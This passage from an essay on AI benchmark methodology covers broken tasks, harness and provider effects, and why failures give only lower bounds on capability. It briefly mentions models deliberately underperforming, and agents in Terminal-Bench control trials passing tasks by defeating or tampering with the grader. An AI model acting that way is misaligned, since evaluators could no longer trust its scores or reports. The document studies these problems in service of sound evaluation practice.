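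The functionalist reply, however, covers only differences that never affect behaviour, so it doesn't apply to the benchmarks in this section. The differences they miss didn't affect behaviour in the test but would elsewhere. A greedy player and a planner will act differently at the first locking door. A model that guesses from the wording of a question about an X-ray will answer wrongly when the patient's lungs don't match the wording. Functionalists should want those situations in the test as much as Kalaitzidis does.

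In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. The remedies that Kalaitzidis proposes, such as disrupting the feedback or changing the task, all work by finding a condition in which the two mechanisms lead to different behaviour. By the paper's own standard, its position would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed by its method. A functionalist could accept that standard as it stands. Knowing about the mechanism is then useful mainly for predicting where behaviour will differ, and so which situations the designers should add.

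## When every model fails a task, is the model or the task at fault?

The pass rate alone can't show whether the model or the task is at fault. Unlike the weaknesses in the previous section, a zero at least attracts suspicion, but a missing ability is only one of several possible causes.

If every model fails the date-repair task, the bug may be too hard for them to fix, or they may not have been given a package they need or the function name that the hidden tests use. The task's author may have got the reference answer wrong, say by treating 1900 as a leap year, so a correct repair doesn't match it. Or the grader may reject correct work because it accepts only one exact wording in an error message.

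One legitimate pass would show that a task has a solution and that the grader accepts it, which would resolve most of the doubt about whether the task is at fault. Even many failures can't prove that no solution exists or that the grader would reject one, so when every model scores zero, someone has to inspect the task to find out why.

### Why hard benchmarks collect broken tasks

Designers of frontier benchmarks want tasks that today's models fail, because a benchmark that models already solve can't measure further progress. The obvious way to get such tasks is to run the models on many candidates and keep the ones they can't solve, but this also keeps every task that nobody can pass.

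Suppose that 5% of 1,000 candidate tasks are so broken that no model can pass them, and that models solve 90% of the 950 sound ones. If the designers keep only the tasks that every model fails, they are left with 95 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones. The broken share has risen from 5% to 34% because the designers discarded 855 sound tasks and no broken ones.

In general, if a share b of the candidates is broken and models solve a share s of the sound ones:

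share of unsolved tasks that are broken = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

| Share of sound tasks that models solve | Sound tasks left unsolved | Broken tasks | Broken share of the unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

This happens even if nobody filters the tasks deliberately, because improving models solve more of the sound tasks and keep failing the broken ones. In the last row, they fail about 6% of the original 1,000 tasks. Anyone who reports that the best models still can't do that 6% is mostly describing defects in the benchmark.

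In the 90% case, an auditor can therefore find all 50 broken tasks by reading the 145 unsolved ones instead of all 1,000.

### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

Terminal-Bench is a family of benchmarks in which agents do technical work through a computer's command line. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production record of the third version, also known as Frontier-Bench 0.1, to see whether scores of zero reflected the models' limits or flaws in the tasks. The record covers 1,081 pull requests (proposed additions or changes to the benchmark), 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, which cost the project $105,933 in agent fees.

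Of those trials, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents, or about 33 per task. The rest were controls. In 1,605, the benchmark's staff ran the author's reference solution. In 1,309, they submitted nothing, and in 4,668, they told an agent to pass by any route it could find. An "honest pass" is a success in an ordinary attempt, and 125 tasks had none.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put these 125 tasks through a series of checks and gave each task the first label that fitted:

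| Check, in order | Label if the answer is yes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the author's reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Did infrastructure problems cause at least half of the ordinary failures? | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| Is there firm evidence that an agent can pass by defeating the grader? | Passable only by exploiting the grader | 4 |
| Is there at least one run of the reference solution on record, and did every such run pass? | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
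| None of the above | Uncertified | 21 |

For the third check, they required an artifact, such as an altered file, that was still in place when the grader ran and defeated it. A suspicious gap in scores was not enough, nor was tampering that the agent then undid.

So 26 of the 125 zeros (21%) involve a known fault. It is unclear whether another 21 (17%) do, because the record contains neither a successful run of the reference solution nor a clear failure. The remaining 78 (62%) may reflect real difficulty, though the evidence for this varies a good deal.

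The number of tasks that count as working depends on the requirements. Of the 125 tasks, 85 have a reference solution that passed at least once. If infrastructure failures must also stay below half, 79 remain, and if there must also be no firm evidence of an exploit, 78 remain. Only 25 of those have a reference solution that ran at least twice. For the other 53, the only evidence that the task works is one successful run.

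Two tasks with the same score of zero show why the checks are needed. Agents failed all 33 ordinary attempts at iron-codex. The reference solution passes, infrastructure problems were not the main cause of the failures, and the median failed attempt used 275,373 output tokens, so the agents evidently did a lot of work before they failed. This zero is some evidence about what the agents can do, but it does not rule out a low success rate. If every attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 33 failures in a row. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before any real work began, so that zero is no evidence about what the agents can do.

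The labels required some judgment. A panel of automatic judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 disputed trials, and its majority agreed with the researchers' labels on 41 of them. The exact threshold for infrastructure failures matters less, since moving it to nearby values changed one to three tasks.

### What "certified unsolved" leaves open

The best label that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues give a task means that one known solution works, the task has no visible faults, and every agent they tried failed in one particular set-up. They say this doesn't prove the task is intrinsically hard.

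The agents may also have failed before reaching the part of the task that was supposed to be difficult, like the model that runs out of steps before the locking door. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found attempts that agents spent largely on set-up and dependencies. They left a case unresolved when the records didn't show which part of the task had stopped the agent.

A more serious gap is that the reference solution can pass even when the instruction leaves out something essential, because the task's author knows what the hidden tests expect. The grader may also accept the author's approach and reject every other correct one. Running the same solution twice doesn't help with either problem, but a second solution by someone who has seen only the instruction would.

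Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also propose an experiment, which they have not run, to test whether agents fail because they lack information or because they lack ability. Researchers would write a series of hints in advance, keep everything else fixed, and give agents a little more help in each round. If agents reliably succeed after one small hint, the original instruction probably lacked something. If they need most of the solution, a real gap in ability becomes more plausible. But a small hint could also give away the key idea that agents were meant to find themselves, so someone would still have to judge whether the hint contained a fact or an insight.

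For tasks that agents sometimes pass, the number of output tokens a pass takes is another clue. The researchers took 346 such tasks and compared the honest pass that used the fewest tokens on each. The median was 24,829 tokens for the rarely passed tasks and 12,388 for the others, and a randomly chosen rarely passed task took more tokens than a randomly chosen task from the other group 75% of the time. This suggests that low pass rates often go with real work, but the comparison is biased towards that result. The minimum of twenty passes will tend to be lower than the minimum of one, so rarely passed tasks will tend to have higher minimums even if a typical pass takes the same number of tokens.

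### What the rejected tasks looked like

The Terminal-Bench record also shows that the maintainers filter tasks for difficulty. It includes 555 submissions that they closed without accepting, most often because the task was too easy. Candidates rejected for that reason had an average honest pass rate of 64%, so the pass rate is somewhat useful for sorting tasks.

It is no use for telling a hard task from a bad one. Ambiguous or underspecified submissions had an average pass rate of 17%, and those with broken or unpredictable set-ups had 18%. Submissions in a mixed category, where the grader was fitted too closely to one solution or the task was simply too hard, had 10%. A designer who kept everything below 20% would have welcomed many of the very tasks that reviewers threw out. Of the 349 rejected submissions that got as far as a trial, about 42% had a pass rate of 20% or less. (A language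 model assigned the rejection reasons by reading each review thread once, so the categories are rough.)

Human review therefore kept a lot of false difficulty out of the benchmark. The 26 faulty zeros either got past review or had not yet come up for repair.

Tasks can also break after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to 28 tasks in the previous version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, roughly a third of the benchmark. In 43% of these, something outside the task had changed, such as a package version, a public web service or the content of a web page. In 29%, the memory or disk limits were too tight, sometimes even for the reference solution. The repaired version provides at least one and a half times the resources the reference solution needs. The most common defect, found in 57% of the 28 tasks, was a mismatch between the instructions and what the grader checked.

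### SWE-bench Pro and the limits of a working reference solution

That kind of mismatch is especially common in benchmarks that draw on real software projects. SWE-bench Pro's designers collected past changes to existing programs. A model receives a description of a change and has to write code that passes the new tests without breaking anything that worked before. The tests and the reference solution come from the same change, so the reference solution usually passes. Even so, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

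An automated filter at OpenAI checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set). In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

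The reviewers sorted the defects into four types. Some tests require implementation details that the instruction never mentions. Some instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. Some instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three types can make a capable model fail. In the fourth, the tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named insufficient testing as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

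Models can therefore pass broken tasks, and the scores show that they have. The best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right that only 482 tasks are sound, the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Some of these passes presumably came from tests that check too little, and others may have come from memory or a lucky guess at a function's name. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, about a related benchmark, reports that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass underspecified tests.

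This complicates the worked example above, which assumed that models always fail broken tasks. In a real benchmark, models pass some broken tasks, and an audit of only the failures will miss them.

No one has independently confirmed the 30% figure, and OpenAI sells coding models whose failures look better if the tasks are at fault. The figure could also be too low, because the detailed reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks and not any defects the filter missed among the other 445. The closest thing to an outside check is in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, where one person claims to have audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken", so the two estimates are compatible, but the second doesn't prove the first. OpenAI's result led it to withdraw its earlier recommendation that other developers adopt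 the benchmark.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems to test AI models. Any flaws therefore can't be blamed on reused material, as they might be with the software tests, which were not originally written with AI models in mind. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, which earns one point or none.

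In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. Among the 50 hardest, known as Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

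The errors may not all have been fatal. If all 19 in Tier 4 were, a perfect mathematician would have scored at most 62% on the old version. When this many problems are defective, the unsolved ones become suspect long before models approach the highest possible score. For example, if a third of the problems have an error that makes every model fail, and models solve half of the sound ones, then half of the unsolved problems are faulty.

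The errors seem to have had little effect on comparisons between models. An aggregator page, backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relays from Epoch AI that scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar. This report is second-hand, but it is what one would expect if most of the errors caused every model to be marked wrong. The old version could still show that one model was better than another, but it was a poor measure of how much difficult mathematics any of them could do.

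### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute over zero scores began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models (models that write out long reasoning before they answer) fail on puzzles beyond a certain size. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the result. Within days, critics replied that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve. Both sides were partly right.

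In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a few related models on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. Each model usually made 25 attempts at each size, without tools such as a programming environment, and a simulator checked every move. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or close to it beyond some size. The researchers took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason.

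#### River Crossing

In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple researchers used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger groups. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the limit for each boat size. A two-person boat can take at most three pairs across and a three-person boat at most five, while a boat for four or more can take any number.

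Even a perfect solver would have scored zero from six pairs upwards, so those zeros were worthless as evidence of what the models could do. Lawsen also claims that models received these zeros for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but offers no River Crossing transcripts to support this.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, explaining that larger groups need a four-person boat, which changes the puzzle's structure. This indirectly concedes the point. Their stronger argument is that most of their models already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings. The first illegal move typically came around the fourth crossing.

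Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions and ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with the two-person boat, on which the Apple team's models had failed, and it took 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. The second result is less impressive than it sounds. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat as a ferry and bring over one other pair on each trip, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. A solver who notices this needs 197 crossings for 100 pairs, nearly all of them alike, and hardly has to plan at all. The hardest versions for Gemini were four and five pairs with the three-person boat, where few solutions exist. (In their discussion, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also describe larger groups with that boat as having many solutions, which contradicts their own rule.)

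The correction removed the impossible puzzles, but the remaining ones were still difficult. Their difficulty depended more on how scarce solutions were than on the number of people.

#### Tower of Hanoi

Here the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length, from 255 moves for eight disks to 8,191 for thirteen. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, which comes to about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had 64,000 tokens available, so they were again certain to fail above twelve disks, whatever their ability, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes.

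But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks. The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain this too, because it assumed that models would write out the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up the budget at about seven disks. Readers objected that models don't do that. Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. He then argued that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long. The evidence is a transcript from Twitter in which a model breaks off a solution, writing that this is to keep it short.

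Models may sometimes fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because they cut long answers short, but that doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues describe. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came about 40 to 50 moves into a 255-move solution, and with ten disks about 100 moves into one of 1,023. A model that only cut its answer short would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which kept each answer short. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most of those runs, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

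Occasional slips could explain the failures without a collapse of reasoning. Suppose a model follows the correct method but makes a random error on 1% of its moves. It will solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight, and its first error will come after about 100 moves on average. This pattern looks much like the published results. Asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't help, since the model still has to make all 255 moves to solve the eight-disk puzzle.

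Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out an explanation like this by rerunning DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. It collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. That rules out bad luck in the sampling, but a model's most probable token can also be a slip. Claude's results are better evidence. It went wrong within 50 moves on twelve disks but got through more than 100 on ten, and with a constant rate of slips it should have lasted about as long on both. Careless errors probably account for part of the collapse, and something about larger puzzles makes the models worse even at the early moves.

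Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple researchers reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so a model can reproduce one without working anything out. Both are right about their own test. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, while listing the moves shows whether it can carry out the method unaided for hundreds of steps. If capability means reliable success, a model can have the first ability and lack the second.

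#### The other claims

The paper's most striking claim was that models did no better on Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the solution algorithm. Critics answered that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so the prompt gave them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle, printed in their appendix, is a search that tries every legal move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to do all the searching, so the experiment doesn't show that models fail when they only have to carry out prescribed steps.

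Lawsen noted that the prompt for the fourth puzzle, Blocks World, included an instruction to find the shortest possible sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest one is a much harder problem. The prompt in the revised paper no longer includes that instruction.

Another finding has held up better. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less working, although most of its token budget was unused. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop with Gemini in their step-by-step version of Tower of Hanoi. The cause is unclear. The models may stop early on long problems, or may have learned in training that long working rarely helps with them.

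Even without the impossible and oversized puzzles, the paper supports the claim that several reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, failed solvable puzzles whose solutions fit well within their output limits. It doesn't establish the "fundamental" barrier to reasoning that made the headlines. Shojaee and colleagues say that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning, and suggest that models may have seen few examples of River Crossing in training. A different model from the same year solved the small River Crossing puzzles that the models they tested could not.

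## Can the way a test is run hide an ability the model has?

Suppose the date-repair task now includes the package, gives complete instructions and accepts any correct solution. A model that can fix the bug may still fail because the harness cuts it off after fifty commands, deletes its early notes to save space, or records a dropped connection as a wrong answer. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and training testers use to bring out a model's best performance. When elicitation is weak, failure on even a sound task can be poor evidence of what the model can do. Even careful elicitation can miss an ability if the model deliberately underperforms.

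In the clearest recent example of a hidden ability, the problem was how much of its own earlier work the model could see.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and must work out the rules and goal by acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of ten people finished it when they first encountered it. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.50%.

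In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same set of unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The difference lay in what the model could remember from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the visible notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and when the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. The two headline runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, but the gap appears at every level:

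| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A bigger budget doesn't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less ($17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort). ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation only once, but chance is very unlikely to produce gaps this large at all six effort levels. Chance might explain why low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness, or a model with its private reasoning switched off may do more of its thinking in the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

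OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders examined why that model did badly in the official harness. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but the foundation's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

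ARC Prize treats the two Astra figures as measures of different things. The 62.7% measures how Astra compares with other models when all of them use the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with the context management that OpenAI designed for it. The second figure is the better guide to whether Astra can learn and win these games at all. Astra could evidently have won most of the levels it lost in the Standard harness, but it had trouble keeping track of its own work.

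Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness, still a very large improvement.

### The model alone or the model with its harness

The dispute behind these numbers is about what a benchmark should test. The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. So at launch it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and kept harnesses designed for the games off its official leaderboard.

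The foundation had evidence for this rule. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A handcrafted harness can contain a strategy that helps in some games but not in others. To illustrate the problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, which requires no ability from the model.

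OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. It therefore argues that they are not tricks for winning puzzle games. A harness that removes them creates conditions that users of those products don't face, so OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use both.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each provider uses different settings, but thought this was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

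Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that comparing models and comparing complete systems are both legitimate, but that testers should not merge the results into one ranking. To compare models, testers should use the same prompts, planning routine, memory, tool handling, environment, grader and budget for each. To compare complete systems, they should let each entrant use its own prompts, memory and tools, but keep the tasks, grader, access rules and resource limits the same. The researchers compare this to motor racing, where testing an engine on a bench and timing a car on a track are both valid, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better.

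They also concede that a shared harness may suit one family of models more than another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a method for training models inside existing harnesses. Training with Polar raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own developer's harness, and by 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex. The most likely explanation is that the model could already use Qwen Code well but needed training to use Codex. Before that training, a low score in Codex would have partly reflected unfamiliarity with the software.

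Giving every model the same harness makes a comparison orderly, but the results still depend on the harness as well as the model. To judge whether a model has an ability, testers need to know whether the harness supplies what the test is supposed to measure. A recording of the winning moves shows a player how to win a particular game, but general-purpose memory doesn't. A strategy guide written by someone who has seen similar games falls in between, so testers have to judge how much of the model's success came from the guide.

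### How much the harness usually matters

Astra's 37-point gap is large, but other models' scores also change with the harness. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects further cases. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own coding product. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in several harnesses, reported differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model.

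These are mostly the largest differences anyone found, and other comparisons found much smaller ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three recent models on long AI research tasks with Claude Code, each model's native harness and an open-source alternative. Changing the harness changed a model's best score from three attempts by at most 0.035, and the models kept the same order. Average scores changed somewhat more, by up to 0.055, which suggests that the harness mainly affected how consistently the models succeeded. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tried three harnesses on investment-banking tasks and found a modest effect on quality but a large one on running time.

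Epoch AI's researchers think that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness, and *Finding the Right Fit* cites the same finding from an earlier benchmark. Astra's results show that a very strong model can be sensitive too. Whether the harness removes something the task needs may predict sensitivity better than the model's strength does. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to build on what it learned many moves ago, so losing its reasoning after each move severely handicaps it. The same loss would hardly matter on a test of unconnected questions.

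On such tests, the wording of the prompt now matters less than it used to. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult four-option multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on it with different prompts and sampling settings, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that difference isn't statistically significant.

Researchers can run every model in every harness to find out whether a harness helps all models or only some. *When Agents Fail* (2026) does this with three models, four harnesses and six benchmarks, which takes 35,472 scheduled attempts, more than most benchmark teams can afford.

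### Provider errors, limits and refusals

Testers often reach an open model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Epoch AI's researchers sent the same GPQA Diamond questions to the same models through different providers and got different scores for every model they tried. GLM-4.6 varied most, scoring around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others on Epoch AI's chart, as described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

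Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or cut the model off at a lower limit than they had advertised. In this experiment, Epoch AI's researchers retried each request up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a failure. They don't normally do that for published scores, but it shows what happens when a tester does. If a share e of requests fails for reasons unrelated to the question:

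recorded score = (1 − e) × score without errors

With half the requests lost, a model that would score 80% gets 40%.

A provider fault can also mislead testers without producing a visible error. Testers sent a reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss through an intermediary, but it didn't reach Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who didn't notice the fault might have concluded that thinking longer doesn't help this model.

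Limits on output have similar effects, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, but some providers allow fewer. ARC-AGI-3 limits actions instead. Its launch rules stop a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, because a model that slow would earn only about 4% for that level anyway. But a model has to finish each level before it starts the next, so one that is stopped early may also miss later levels, which carry more weight.

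Testers must then decide what to do with runs that never finished. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the foundation marked unfinished tasks as incorrect for models that could not produce complete output. But its testing policy allows it to leave out a whole reasoning level if timeouts persist, as long as it explains the omission. Leaving out the result is safer when measuring what the model can do, though a timeout is still a failure for a customer who needs to depend on the service.

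Harding and Sharadin would discard refusals instead of counting them as failures. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter may also block a request before the model generates anything. If the test records only a missing answer, the tester can't tell whether the filter blocked the request or the model couldn't solve the task, so the tester needs a separate log of what the filter did.

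### Single runs and repeated attempts

The number of attempts also matters, because a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. They measured reliability with an index that is 100% when a model always passes or always fails each question, and 0% when it passes every question half the time. GPT-5-mini was the most reliable at 90.2%, and GLM-4.6 was the least reliable at 76.3%.

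A single run produces a model's less usual result on about 5% of questions for GPT-5-mini and 12% for GLM-4.6, calculated by halving the distance from 100%. The less usual result can be a pass or a failure, so a single run doesn't systematically lower a model's average score. But it is a poor basis for claims about a particular task, because a model that passes the task two times in three will fail a single attempt one time in three.

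The paper is better known for its subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*. The 82% is the share of errors, averaged over the benchmarks, that disappears when the best answer is chosen from many attempts by 21 models. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Fowler and colleagues calculated that always using the best model for each question would raise the average to 88.8% and remove 54% of the errors. They then let every model try every question ten times and assumed that a perfect judge would pick out any correct answer at no cost. Choosing from these 210 attempts per question raised the average to 95.2%, a level no single model reaches.

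On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the pooled score was 74.2%, against 40.8% for the best single model, at about 47 times the cost. This is at least evidence that some model could complete the tasks on some attempt. Pooled scores on multiple-choice tests are much weaker evidence because models can guess the answers. If 21 models guessed at random on GPQA Diamond, at least one would be right on 99.8% of the questions, so the perfect pooled score there is almost worthless as evidence. All eleven researchers list an affiliation with Martian, a company that develops software for routing questions to different models. Large gains from combining models are good for that business.

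Best-of-ten scores matter when answers are easy to check, as with code that has a thorough set of tests. The average over repeated runs is the better measure of whether a model can do something reliably.

### Why failure gives only a lower bound

On the conditional account of capability, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed under at least one suitable set of conditions. A genuine success under poor conditions therefore shows that the model can do at least that much, but a model that fails under them might still succeed with a better harness, a larger budget or a more suitable prompt. A score under weak elicitation is a lower bound on capability because trying more conditions can raise the best result but can't lower it.

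Bayes' rule gives the same asymmetry. Weaker elicitation makes a failure count less against the model, but a pass can be just as informative. Capable models pass the good test from earlier 90% of the time and incapable ones 10%. If a poor harness halves both rates, to 45% and 5%, capable models are still nine times as likely to pass, so one pass still raises the probability of capability from 50% to 90%. But one failure lowers it only to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.95), or about 37%, instead of 10%.

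A score of zero only shows that the model's ability is at least zero, which was true before the test. It is evidence that the model lacks the ability only to the extent that the testers made a serious effort to elicit it. This matters a great deal when someone wants to rule out a dangerous capability.

The bound holds only if the model produced the successes itself, so replaying human moves doesn't establish one. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the bound. If a model has the same true score in five harnesses, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 5 points, the highest of the five will be about 6 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

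### Weak elicitation in academic research

Results from weakly elicited models are often presented to readers as claims about what "AI" can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They included 18,574 papers and measured how far the tested models were behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale of general capability.

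The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The lag is real, but its size is much less certain than it appears, because most papers don't give the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor estimated many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose newer models, so the smaller gap may not hold for the other papers.

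A separate problem is that papers often don't report how the model was run. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular models tested. A doctor who reads that language models fail at diagnosis may not learn that the study used a small model without reasoning, tools or web search.

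Several mild restrictions can combine into a severe one. If nine independent settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, together they preserve 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another. Their worked example ends with about 12% of frontier performance, but it is weaker evidence than this arithmetic because four of its steps change the model as well as the setting.

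They didn't repeat any of the papers' tests, and they don't claim that the findings would change with a frontier model and better elicitation. Some of the failures would probably persist. Finding out which ones requires new runs, and few of the papers report their set-ups fully enough to show what a new run should change.

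## What can still be learned when scores bunch at the top or the bottom?

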